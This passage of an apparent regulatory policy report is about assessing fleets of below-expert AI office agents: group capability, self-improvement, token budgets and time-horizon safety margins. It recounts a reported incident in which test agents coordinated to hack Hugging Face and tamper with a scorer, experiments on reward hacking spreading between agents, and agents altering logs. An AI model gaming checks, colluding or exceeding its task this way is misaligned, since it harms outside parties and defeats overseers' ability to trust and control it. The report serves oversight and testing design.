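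The applicant might escape both controls. Aguirre would require regular permission from a governor only for connected clusters at least as powerful as about 1,000 H100 chips, and the applicant needs about 260. Lowering the threshold would bring many more businesses under the rules. He acknowledges that faster chips will bring smaller and smaller clusters under the rules even if the threshold stays the same, that better algorithms may make limits on computation less effective, and that people will object to the surveillance.

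### Why markets could recover

Prices recovered within minutes in 2010, other firms kept trading after Knight's loss, and regulators added safeguards. These outcomes are not enough to conclude that society can let fast agents fail and improve the rules afterward.

Recovery was possible because the exchanges had records of the trades and the authority to cancel them, and prices from moments earlier showed which trades were plainly wrong. The E-Mini also traded on a single exchange that could halt all trading in it at once. Shares traded in many places without a common pause, and some fell much further. But in 2012 the exchanges let most of Knight's trades stand, which is why the mistake cost the firm so much.

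Learning was also less reliable than the objection assumes. Six months after the flash crash, the SEC adopted a rule requiring brokers to have automatic controls on their orders. Knight reviewed its systems and concluded that it complied. In October 2011 it lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in the live market. Knight fixed that problem without checking whether other systems could also send bad orders, and it suffered the much larger loss ten months later.

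Most of an office agent's work lacks at least one of the features that helped markets recover.

| Task | Can someone undo it? | Useful delay | Cost of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying a supplier | Only if the bank recovers the money before the recipient moves it | A day for new suppliers, an hour for others | Some late payments |
| Emailing a customer | No, though a correction can follow | A few minutes | Slower replies |
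| Deleting records | Yes, if a separate backup exists | A month before final erasure | More storage, and private data kept for longer |
| Booking travel | Often, sometimes for a fee | An hour | Fares may rise |
| Running code that the agent wrote | Depends on what the code could reach | None, if it runs in a sealed workspace | Fewer tasks the agent can do |

Office agents don't act through an exchange, but the applicant could build something similar for its own fleet. It could send every outside action through one gateway that keeps a record, applies the delays and can halt all the copies. This works only if the agents have no other way to act. An agent whose code can reach the open internet could bypass the gateway, and agents that have spread beyond their operator would be outside it.

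The authority can measure the reaction time instead of accepting the applicant's estimate. It could introduce a harmless fault without warning, at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, and count the actions that pass through the gateway before the agents stop.

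## Testing what agents do together

A surprise fault shows how quickly the applicant can stop its agents, but not what the agents might do if they could pass information to one another. Hammond and colleagues point out that developers test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact. A group can sometimes do what none of its members could do alone, so finding that each copy is below expert level doesn't show what 20,000 copies could do together.

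### How a group gets past its members' limits

Dividing the work is the most familiar way for a group to do more than its members could alone. A bookkeeper who can't program and a programmer who can't keep books can build accounting software together. Copies of one model have the same skills, so they gain less from dividing work than that pair does. But one copy may have a login that another lacks, or more of its computing budget left.

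A group can also share discoveries, which can help far more than repeated attempts alone. Suppose a plan depends on five discoveries, and an agent has one chance in a hundred of making each of them. A lone agent makes all five about once in ten billion tries. If a thousand agents work separately, the chance that at least one makes all five is about one in ten million. But if they share what they find, only one agent has to make each discovery, and the group makes all five more than 99.9 percent of the time. This assumes that the agents' chances are independent and that they can tell a real discovery from a false one.

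An agent in a group can run experiments that would be pointless for an agent working alone. If an agent wrecks its own workspace to see what happens, its run ends and it can't use the result, but the other agents in the group can.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort group failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to fit their actions together. Conflict occurs when agents with partly different goals reach a result that could have been better for one of them without being worse for any other. Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, and it is usually secret and harmful to somebody else.

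To show how easily miscoordination arises, Hammond and colleagues trained one model to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as drivers do in America, and another to pull over to the left, as they do in India. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in two. As an example of conflict, they cite a test in which language models shared a resource, such as fish in a lake, and even the best models used it up nearly half the time. Their example of collusion is the German gasoline market, where adopting pricing algorithms raised margins by 28 percent in places with two competing sellers.

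The applicant's agents could fail in any of these ways. Two copies working for one firm might both pay the same invoice. Copies working for a buyer and a supplier might fight over a late fee until the firms stop trading. If many competing firms use copies of one model to write their quotes, prices might rise without any owner asking for it.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as models improve, but say conflict and collusion could get worse. Keeping agents below expert level therefore probably makes them more likely to get in each other's way and less likely to collude successfully.

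### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety lab, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the agents formed a group and what the group did.

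OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent had to use one particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. An estimated 30 to 40 percent of the exercises were accidentally made impossible to solve that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some noticed that they could leave messages in a store of software packages that all the agents used. On the evening of July 8, one of them posted a request for help there. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours. By July 13, about 1,200 had taken part and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

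One agent became a leader without being appointed. About ten hours after the first message, this agent, which had the same task as the first poster but a much larger remaining budget, asked for the first poster's notes and took over its work. It wrote that it should build a way to delegate instead of owning everything. It then sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. The agents that received them often passed parts of the work on. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had at some point received an assignment that originated with the leader. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran the same model, so it probably became the leader more because of its budget and the first poster's notes than because of greater skill.

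The agents also developed rules for working together. An agent could claim a task, veto a proposal or ask others to hold off. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 began publishing cryptographic keys so that others could check who had written a message. The rules often worked, but the agents still miscoordinated a lot. For example, one agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and went ahead when nobody replied.

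Most of this effort came from the agents' mistaken belief that an automated scorer would read the records of their work and reject answers obtained without doing the exercises. Within hours, they had found a way to work out the correct answers like this, and they could have submitted them for full marks because OpenAI's scorer did not check how answers were obtained. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to mislead the scorer or tamper with it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find information there about how the scorer worked.

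One agent found working login details for Hugging Face on July 10 and, early the next morning, a way to extract files. Hundreds of agents then dropped other work to join the attack. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board at the time took part, though some may have done so only briefly. In their written reasoning, agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, and one vetoed a plan to email a real researcher. The investigators found no agent that tried to alert a person.

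The attack faded after many agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at about the same time early on July 12. The investigators think an outside process probably ended them. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. The best support comes from experiments whose results only other agents could use. An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, before the scoring, so it could never see how the scorer worked. Some agents left behind a small program that would report to the board once scoring began, though this might spoil their own score. Coordinators assigned "recruiters" to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to try such experiments. At least one of the reports revealed something new about the scorer.

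The conclusion is still only a judgment. Wijk and colleagues didn't run lone agents for comparison, and they acknowledge that it is hard to know how difficult the milestones were. The group never found a general way past the scorer in the period they studied. AI agents also did much of the reading for the investigation, and Wijk and colleagues worry that these readers may have made the group look more impressive and better coordinated than it was. A researcher told them that the agents in the group had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, so other models may form such groups less readily.

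These agents were highly skilled at hacking, so the incident isn't evidence that below-expert agents could break into a company like Hugging Face. It does show what skilled agents can gain by working as a group. But some parts of it took little skill. Any agent that can write to a shared folder can leave a message there, and the applicant's agents will be able to do that.

### How cheating spreads through a group

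The agent that cited its peers as a reason to continue may have been typical. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test whether agents copy rule-breaking from one another. Vaid registered the designs and predictions in advance. The agents received programming problems that each included one faulty test, which correct code always failed. Vaid told them not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent counted as cheating if it made its code pass the faulty test anyway.

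In Vaid's tests, 7 percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then gave agents a file that showed their teammates' earlier work and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

These figures show that testing single copies can be very misleading. Suppose 16 copies share such a file, and each has an independent 7 percent chance of cheating in the first round. An assessor who tested the copies one at a time would report a problem in 7 percent of runs, but the chance that at least one of the 16 cheats is 69 percent. If the check accepts that cheat, almost all the others may follow in the next round.

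Catching cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated as well. One reason is that agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to get past the faulty test. But how a cheat is labeled also matters. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalized the cheater, the share of agents that cheated fell from 96 to 68 percent.

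Warnings from honest teammates worked well if they came early. After a warning in the team's chat, 20 percent of agents copied a cheat that had no label, while 82 percent copied one that the check had already accepted. Cheating also carried over to new problems. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated on the next problem, compared with 32 percent of the others. The difference largely disappeared when a new copy of the agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes.

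Vaid also planted one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the work of six neighbors. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent over three more rounds, but only to 12 percent when honest agents posted warnings. On another problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so a single bad example does not always lead others to cheat.

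Unlike the Hugging Face incident, these experiments provide some evidence about weak models. Two open-weight models with about 8 billion parameters also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, although they gave single replies instead of working as agents. Not all strong models are susceptible. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time. An authority has to test agents for susceptibility because it can't infer this from their skill.

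All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results don't show how often cheating would start by itself in an office. For an office equivalent, suppose the applicant's payment software accepts any invoice that has an approval number, and one copy makes up a number to clear its queue. If the shared log then lists the invoice as paid, other copies that read the log have a method and a sign that it is acceptable. The applicant could reduce the risk by checking approval numbers against a list that the agents can't see, and by removing rejected work from the log, though Vaid has not tested whether removal helps.

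### Agents that meet but don't cooperate

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, suggests that contact alone does not make agents work together. It opened in late January 2026, and *Let There Be Claws* (2026) cites a report of more than 1.5 million agent sign-ups by February 2. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, put the number at about 2.6 million later that month. They measured whether the agents' posts became more alike, whether agents responded to votes and replies, and whether some agents gained lasting influence. The average content of the posts soon stabilized, but individual agents hardly changed in response to others, and no lasting leaders emerged.

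*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) raises the possibility that agents' activity on Moltbook only thinly imitates how people behave online. *Governance by Design* (2026) cites a finding that agents there succeeded at only 6.7 percent of cooperative tasks.

There is also some evidence that agents influence one another. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites research in which agents shifted toward the kinds of posts that received upvotes, and groups of accounts acted together to steal access keys. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) found that posts with risky instructions were more likely than others to draw replies that enforced norms. That is encouraging, but the study measured what agents wrote, not whether any followed the instructions.

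All these results are hard to interpret because people may be behind much of the activity. Li and colleagues treat every participant as an AI agent, but *When Agents Talk* (2026) notes that people write the files that set an agent's beliefs and posting habits. It also cites an estimate that most active accounts may involve human influence. According to the paper, the main danger is that a few malicious people could steer large numbers of trusting agents.

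The agents on Moltbook had no common task and little to gain from one another's posts. The agents in OpenAI's test mostly ran one model, were trying to get the same result from the same scorer, and could use each other's discoveries immediately. Those differences probably explain the different results better than the number of agents does, since Moltbook had about two thousand times as many. The applicant's fleet falls somewhere in between, because its copies share weights and do similar work but serve different firms and usually have no reason to work together. That could change if they all met the same obstacle, such as a bank's new security check.

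### Whether groups perform better

The strongest claim about groups is that many limited agents could together become a general, highly capable system. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, call this "patchwork AGI." By AGI they mean a system that can do any task people routinely do. In their example, several agents produce a financial report that none of them could have produced alone: one finds news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs the calculations, and a coordinating agent combines the results.

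Tomašev and colleagues expect networks of specialist agents to grow because cheap specialists are good enough for most tasks, while a top model costs too much to use for everything. A network's capability might rise slowly as agents with new skills join, or suddenly when someone introduces a better coordinator. The network might also hire people for narrow jobs that agents can't do. Since there may be no clear moment when a network becomes AGI, the researchers would watch for groups that regularly solve tasks no member can solve alone, and for small clusters of agents that keep exchanging a lot of information.

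This is an argument, not an experimental result, and it applies better to mixed networks than to the applicant's fleet of identical copies. The copies could still specialize somewhat, because different harnesses bring out different skills in a model, as Tomašev and colleagues point out.

Results from experiments are less dramatic. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four group designs. In one design, agents worked separately and software joined their results. In the others, agents debated as equals, followed a coordinator, or did some of both. The study tested these designs with nine models on six kinds of task, giving each group the same total computing budget as a single agent. The table shows how much the groups' average scores differed from a single agent's.

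| Task | Worst group design | Best group design |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | −35% | +9% |
| Common office tasks | −11% | +6% |
| Command-line work on a computer | −19% | +2% |
| Software repairs | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

The results depend mostly on whether the work can be divided. In financial analysis, several agents could search different sources at once, but in the Minecraft task each step depended on the one before. A single agent could make an item by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting it. A group assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check supplies that every agent could already see, and it used much of its budget on messages about unnecessary work.

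Kim and colleagues also found that groups tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time. On office tasks, where single agents averaged 63 percent, grouping made little difference. On financial analysis, single agents averaged 35 percent and groups with a coordinator averaged 63 percent, so an assessor who tested only one agent would have badly underestimated what the group could do. These results matter for a limit on capability because they suggest that weak agents often gain more from grouping than strong ones.

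The losses offer limited reassurance because the agents shared a fixed computing budget, so each added agent left less for the others. A company that adds copies normally adds computing power too, and each agent in OpenAI's test had its own budget. Kim and colleagues therefore show that grouping agents is often an inefficient use of a given amount of computing power, not that a large group can do less than one of its members. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) also measured efficiency. In its tests of agents building web applications, computing use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger groups.

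The models in Kim's study date from 2025, and newer ones may coordinate better. The study's formula for predicting scores also explains only about 37 percent of the variation among systems. An authority could use it to choose which group designs to test, but would still need to test them.

### How to test a group

The assessor first needs to know which copies can reach one another. The applicant's diagram is not enough, since the agents in OpenAI's test communicated through a package store that nobody had intended for messages. One method is to put a harmless, unique phrase in one copy's workspace and check whether it appears in another's. Some channels will have to stay open because, if two of the applicant's customers trade with each other, their agents will exchange emails every week as part of the job.

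The main experiment should compare three arrangements on the same tasks:

1. One copy works alone.
2. Many copies work separately, and the assessor counts a task as solved if any of them solves it.
3. The same number of copies, with the same total budget, can share messages and files.

The performance gap between one copy and many separate copies measures the value of repeated attempts. Any further gain when the copies can communicate comes from working together. The assessor should try several group designs, including one with a coordinator, and record the best result as well as the average, because a malicious user would choose the design that works best. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking more closely at tasks that only the connected group solves.

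Some of the tasks should tempt the agents to misbehave. The assessor could include an impossible task, a flawed check that accepts a shortcut, and a planted agent that takes the shortcut first. The assessor would then record how many agents copy the shortcut, whether any report it to a person, and whether a warning stops it from spreading.

The test also has to last long enough. More than two days passed between the first message on the agents' board and the mass attack on Hugging Face, so a one-day test would have recorded a lot of cheating but no attack. The agents should work in a sealed copy of the office systems, with fake money and fake customers. The assessor should keep the logs on machines that the agents can't reach. In about 7 percent of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents had made the log show something other than what happened, though only in small trials.

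The number of groups tested matters more than the number of agents. Members of a group influence one another, so 300 well-behaved agents in one group are closer to one observation than to 300. If 60 separate groups show no serious failure, the assessor can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 5 percent of such groups would fail. Lowering that figure to 1 percent takes about 300 groups without a serious failure. With 16 copies in each group, the test would need 4,800 copies and cost about $3,000 a day, at the applicant's 62 cents per copy. Running 300 groups of 256 would cost about $48,000 a day, so the assessor might run many small groups and only a few large ones.

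If connected copies reach expert level across a broad range of tasks, the authority should treat the fleet as a Tier 3 system, even though each copy on its own would belong in Tier 2. The applicant could avoid this by keeping the copies apart, since most office work doesn't require them to share anything. The assessor would then repeat the hidden-phrase test after every change to the harness, because a new shared memory or tool could reconnect the copies.

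## Estimating how far an agent can improve after its assessment

A new memory or tool can also make each copy more capable, even if the copies never communicate. An office agent may gain ability for as long as it is in use, but the case for permitting below-expert agents depends on each agent staying at its assessed level. The authority therefore needs to estimate how much an agent could gain and how soon those gains would take it past the limit.

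### How an agent comes to exceed its tested level

| Source of the gain | How it works | Example for the office agent |
|---|---|---|
| Better harness | The software divides tasks more sensibly, checks results or retries failures | It compares each invoice with the order before paying |
| New tools | The agent hands over work that its model does badly | A tax calculator |
| More computing power per task | The agent reasons for longer, tries more approaches and fixes more mistakes | A bigger token budget for a disputed bill |
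| Further training | Someone adjusts the weights with new examples | Training on a year of successful jobs |
| Memory and skills | The agent saves notes and working programs and reuses them | A script for one supplier's website |
| Changes the agent makes to itself | The agent edits its own harness and keeps the edits that help | It rewrites the program that reads its spreadsheets |
| Ability the test missed | The model could already do the task, but the test didn't bring this out | The assessor's instructions confused the model, and the applicant's don't |

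Only further training changes the weights, so an authority that only checks whether the weights are the ones it tested will miss everything else in the table. Ability that the test missed leaves the authority just as wrong about what the agent can do as real growth would. The authority also needs to check the agent's tools, because a tool can link to a stronger model, whose skills a test of the agent's own model wouldn't measure.

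### Converting a gain into training compute

Developers usually make models more capable by training them with more computing power. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated how much extra computing power in training would produce the same gain as a cheap improvement made later. They reviewed published results on improvements such as web browsing, worked examples in the instructions, and programs that choose the best of many answers.

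Ten more points on a mathematics test may be a much bigger gain than ten more on a knowledge quiz, so Davidson and colleagues convert each gain into a common unit:

1. Measure the score of a model trained with an amount of computing power *C*.
2. Measure the score of the same model with the improvement.
3. Estimate *C′*, the computing power it would take to train a model that reaches the higher score without the improvement.
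4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

A "compute-equivalent gain" of 5 means that an improvement raised the score by as much as training with five times the compute would have.

One example is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights. Its developers trained it to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It then outscored GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much computing power to train, on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. The extra training therefore improved its scores on those tests as much as multiplying its original training computing power by more than 20 would have, while using only about 0.1 percent of that original amount.

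Most of the improvements that Davidson and colleagues reviewed had a gain above 5. Any extra training typically cost less than 1 percent of the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01 percent. They cite an estimate of $50 million for the computing power that trained GPT-4, so those percentages would be $500,000 and $5,000. Many companies that could not afford to train GPT-4 could therefore afford to improve a model like it.

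These figures are rough because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and have little confidence in any single estimate. A technique that produces a large gain on one kind of task may also produce none on another. OpenAI's InstructGPT, trained on examples and ratings of good answers, had a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions but none on many other language tests. Developers have since built some of these techniques, such as reasoning step by step, into their models, so a 2026 model may gain less from them.

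### Agents that rewrite their own harness

Skilled people can make a model much more capable by working on its harness, as Guan and colleagues did with their worm. An agent that can program may be able to do some of this work itself.

The Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the system in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) tests its changes instead. It started with one simple coding agent that could run commands and edit files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked an agent from its archive, favoring agents with high scores and few descendants. That agent read the logs of its own test runs, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code, without changing the model's weights. The system then tested the new version on programming problems and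 kept it if it could still edit code.

The best agent solved 50 percent of SWE-bench problems, up from 20 percent for the original. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. These gains came from ordinary engineering changes, such as letting the agent view part of a file instead of all of it, or make several attempts at a problem and have a model pick the best.

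Some of the gain didn't carry over to new problems. The score rose by 24 points on the 50 Polyglot problems that guided the search, but by only 16.5 on the full test. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, double the original agent's score, but the one that evolved on Polyglot scored only 24.5 percent on SWE-bench, up from the original's 20 percent. Both benchmarks test programming, so it remains unclear whether a harness that evolved to repair software would be any better at collecting unpaid invoices.

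How much a harness helps also depends on the model inside it. When Zhang and colleagues put other models into the best SWE-bench harness, OpenAI's o3-mini improved from 23 to 33 percent, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved from 19 to 59.5 percent. An authority therefore can't assume that the gain it measures with one model will be the same for another.

Zhang and colleagues expect the underlying model to limit what a self-improving agent can achieve. Gains tapered off quickly in a comparison where the original agent, rather than its improved descendants, made all the changes. A full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. The system could not change how it chose which agents to build on.

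Later systems have removed some of these restrictions. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which uses the performance of an agent's descendants to decide which agents to develop further. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system called Hyperagents can edit even its own procedure for improving itself, and has made gains in more than one domain.

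An agent can also learn during use without changing its harness, by saving what worked. Voyager, a 2023 agent that played Minecraft, stored each program that succeeded and could use the collection in a new game world. If the applicant's copies shared such a collection, one copy's discovery could quickly make all 20,000 more capable. If each copy kept its own, the copies would come to differ in what they can do, and no single copy would be representative of the rest. In both cases, an assessor who tests a new copy with an empty memory would miss what the agent learns over the next six months of use.

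### More computing power per task

An agent may fail a long task only because it ran out of tokens. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that one recent model, given 2.5 million tokens per task, had an 80 percent chance of completing hacking exercises that take a skilled person about 40 minutes. With 50 million tokens, it could do the same for exercises that take about four hours. "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network, has 32 steps and would take an expert roughly 20 hours. No model completed it until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens.

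These budgets are inexpensive for a small model. A copy uses 5 million tokens a day, which cost the applicant 62 cents, so 50 million tokens would cost about $6.

Low token budgets are especially misleading near the limit the authority cares about. AISI finds that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. A tight budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those are the tasks that would show that an agent is above the limit.

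Larger token budgets help much more on some tests than on others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tested six models with far more tokens than evaluators usually allow.

| Test | Usual budget in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
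| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 (on the test's own scale) |

The two software tests show little gain partly because their usual budgets are already large. AISI found that scores on them rose by about 25 percent when the budget increased from 1 to 10 million tokens. Gains level off more clearly on HealthBench, where a budget more than 600 times as large made almost no difference. The FrontierMath result is less certain because it comes from only 12 problems.

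AISI suggests that more computing power helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running the code it has written. McFadyen and colleagues found something similar when they let models answer repeatedly. On Humanity's Last Exam, extra attempts raised the score by 25.2 points when the models were told whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when they were not. Office work probably falls between these cases, because an agent can check that an invoice adds up but can't easily check whether a letter will offend a customer.

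Newer models generally gained more from large budgets, so a below-expert agent may gain less than AISI's example did. The assessor can measure this gain by raising the budget until the agent's score stops rising.

### Measuring ability by the length of tasks

To turn these gains into a safety margin, the authority needs a scale on which it can place both the agent and the limit. The best-known candidate is the time horizon. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the scale comes from more than a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR estimates how long each takes a skilled person, mostly by paying people to do it, and runs the agent six times on each. It then fits a curve to the results:

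chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

Here *t* is the time a task takes a person, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon *h* is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Task length is measured in human time, so an agent with a one-hour horizon may spend minutes or a whole day on an hour-long task.

METR published its latest results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Other tests give similar rates. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for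 hacking tasks before two models beat the trend in spring 2026, and *WeirdML Time Horizons* gives 4.8 months for a set of machine-learning tasks.

### Calculating the margin

Let *c* be the agent's tested horizon, *E* the limit and *D* the number of months in which horizons double. The agent then reaches the limit after

*D* × log₂(*E*/*c*) months.

The logarithm counts the doublings between the agent's level and the limit. Suppose the applicant's agent has a horizon of one hour and the authority sets the limit at eight hours. That leaves three doublings, which take 12 months if each takes four months. If a better harness makes the horizon four times as long, two of the three doublings happen immediately and four months remain.

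| Doubling time | No sudden gain | Fourfold gain | Sixfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7 months (AISI's trend for hacking) | 14.1 months | 4.7 months | 2.0 months |
| 4 months (the example) | 12 months | 4 months | 1.7 months |
| 3.6 months (METR's latest figure) | 10.8 months | 3.6 months | 1.5 months |
| 1.8 months (if progress became twice as fast) | 5.4 months | 1.8 months | 0.7 months |

Both sudden gains are plausible. AISI's model achieved the sixfold gain with a bigger budget. The Darwin Gödel Machine raised its success rate from 20 to 50 percent, which by a rough conversion is close to the fourfold gain. For most of the 2025 models that METR tested, the tasks a model completed half the time were at least four times as long as those it completed 80 percent of the time. The curve of success against task length is symmetrical, so raising success from 20 to 50 percent on the same tasks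 also makes the horizon at least four times as long.

The bottom row is a stress test, but it isn't far-fetched. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's 3.6-month figure may already include some of that acceleration.

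For an agent whose weights stay the same, the formula probably overestimates steady growth. METR's doubling time describes a series of new models from the leading companies, and no one seems to have measured one for a single deployed agent. The applicant's agent would follow the trend only if the applicant kept finding improvements at that rate or replaced the model with a stronger one. The greater danger is a sudden gain, which the applicant could cause in an afternoon by raising the token budget, so the ratio *E*/*c* is more useful here than the number of months. A ratio of eight leaves room for a fourfold or a sixfold gain, but not both if they multiply. Davidson and colleagues found that researchers combine improvements, but couldn't determine how much the combinations add.

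The tested horizon is uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates that if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as times normally vary between people, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. If the applicant's agent actually had a horizon of 2.3 hours, its margin at METR's pace would be 6.5 months rather than 10.8, and a fourfold gain would put it over the limit immediately.

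The choice of tasks can make even more difference. When METR (2026) adopted a larger set of tasks in January, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55 percent. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *WeirdML Time Horizons* gives about 38 hours for the same model. Opus 4.6 was near the top of METR's scale, where there were few tasks, so an agent with a one-hour time horizon should be easier to measure.

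The formula also treats every doubling as equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and found that those between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Raising an agent's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. For an agent with a three-minute horizon, the formula gives a margin of about 26 months, but 12 of those months are for reaching 30 minutes, which could take much less time.

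Davidson and colleagues propose a "safety buffer", in which protective measures begin at a lower level of capability than the one considered dangerous. The authority can calculate how big the buffer should be. If it expects a sudden gain of *g* and will test again after *T* months, the tested horizon should be no more than

*E* / (*g* × 2^(*T*/*D*)).

With an eight-hour limit, a fourfold gain, METR's doubling time and a test every six months, the highest acceptable horizon is 38 minutes. The applicant's one-hour agent would be too capable for a six-month permit, but it could have a permit for 3.6 months.

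### What the time horizon leaves out

An eight-hour limit does not define expert level. METR's tasks are mostly technical, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. The people METR timed were skilled but new to each project, so they took longer than someone who knew the project well would have. METR expects time horizons for different kinds of valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

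METR's time horizon probably overstates how close agents are to experts in ordinary jobs. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates on METR's scale with what OpenAI and Google report about their own research work. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Agents also do worse when a task requires judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful.

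For other purposes, the horizon understates the risk. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so the measure ignores what many copies can do in parallel. A fraudster's agent may need a horizon of only a few minutes to defraud each victim. The horizon also does not measure what the agent can access or whether it follows its instructions. The authority could build a better scale from timed office tasks, such as resolving a disputed bill, but it would still have to test for dangerous skills separately.

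### Changes that should trigger a new assessment

A sensible rule would match the size of the new test to the size of the change to the agent. Repeating the full assessment after every small edit would be wasteful, and waiting for a fixed date would miss sudden gains.

| Change | What to test |
|---|---|
| Any change to the weights | Everything |
| A tool that runs code, opens a new kind of access or calls another model | Everything |
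| A token budget or number of retries above the tested maximum | The longest tasks, at the new maximum |
| A harness change that affects planning, checking or memory | A sample of tasks on both sides of the limit |
| An edit that the agent makes to its own harness | The same sample, before other copies adopt the edit |
| Memory or skills that copies accumulate in use | The same sample every three months, with memories from working copies |
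| A new public technique that improves similar agents | The same sample, with the technique added |
| Nothing known, but half the calculated margin has passed | Everything |

If a sample shows that the agent's horizon has doubled, the agent has used a third of its margin, and the authority should repeat the full assessment. Between tests, the applicant's logs can provide a warning with little extra work, since they record whether the agent has begun to finish jobs that it used to pass to people.

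The rule should refer to the model's weights, because a product can keep its name while its model changes. AISI tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview within weeks of each other. The later version was the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", another of AISI's simulated networks, and succeeded in three of ten attempts.

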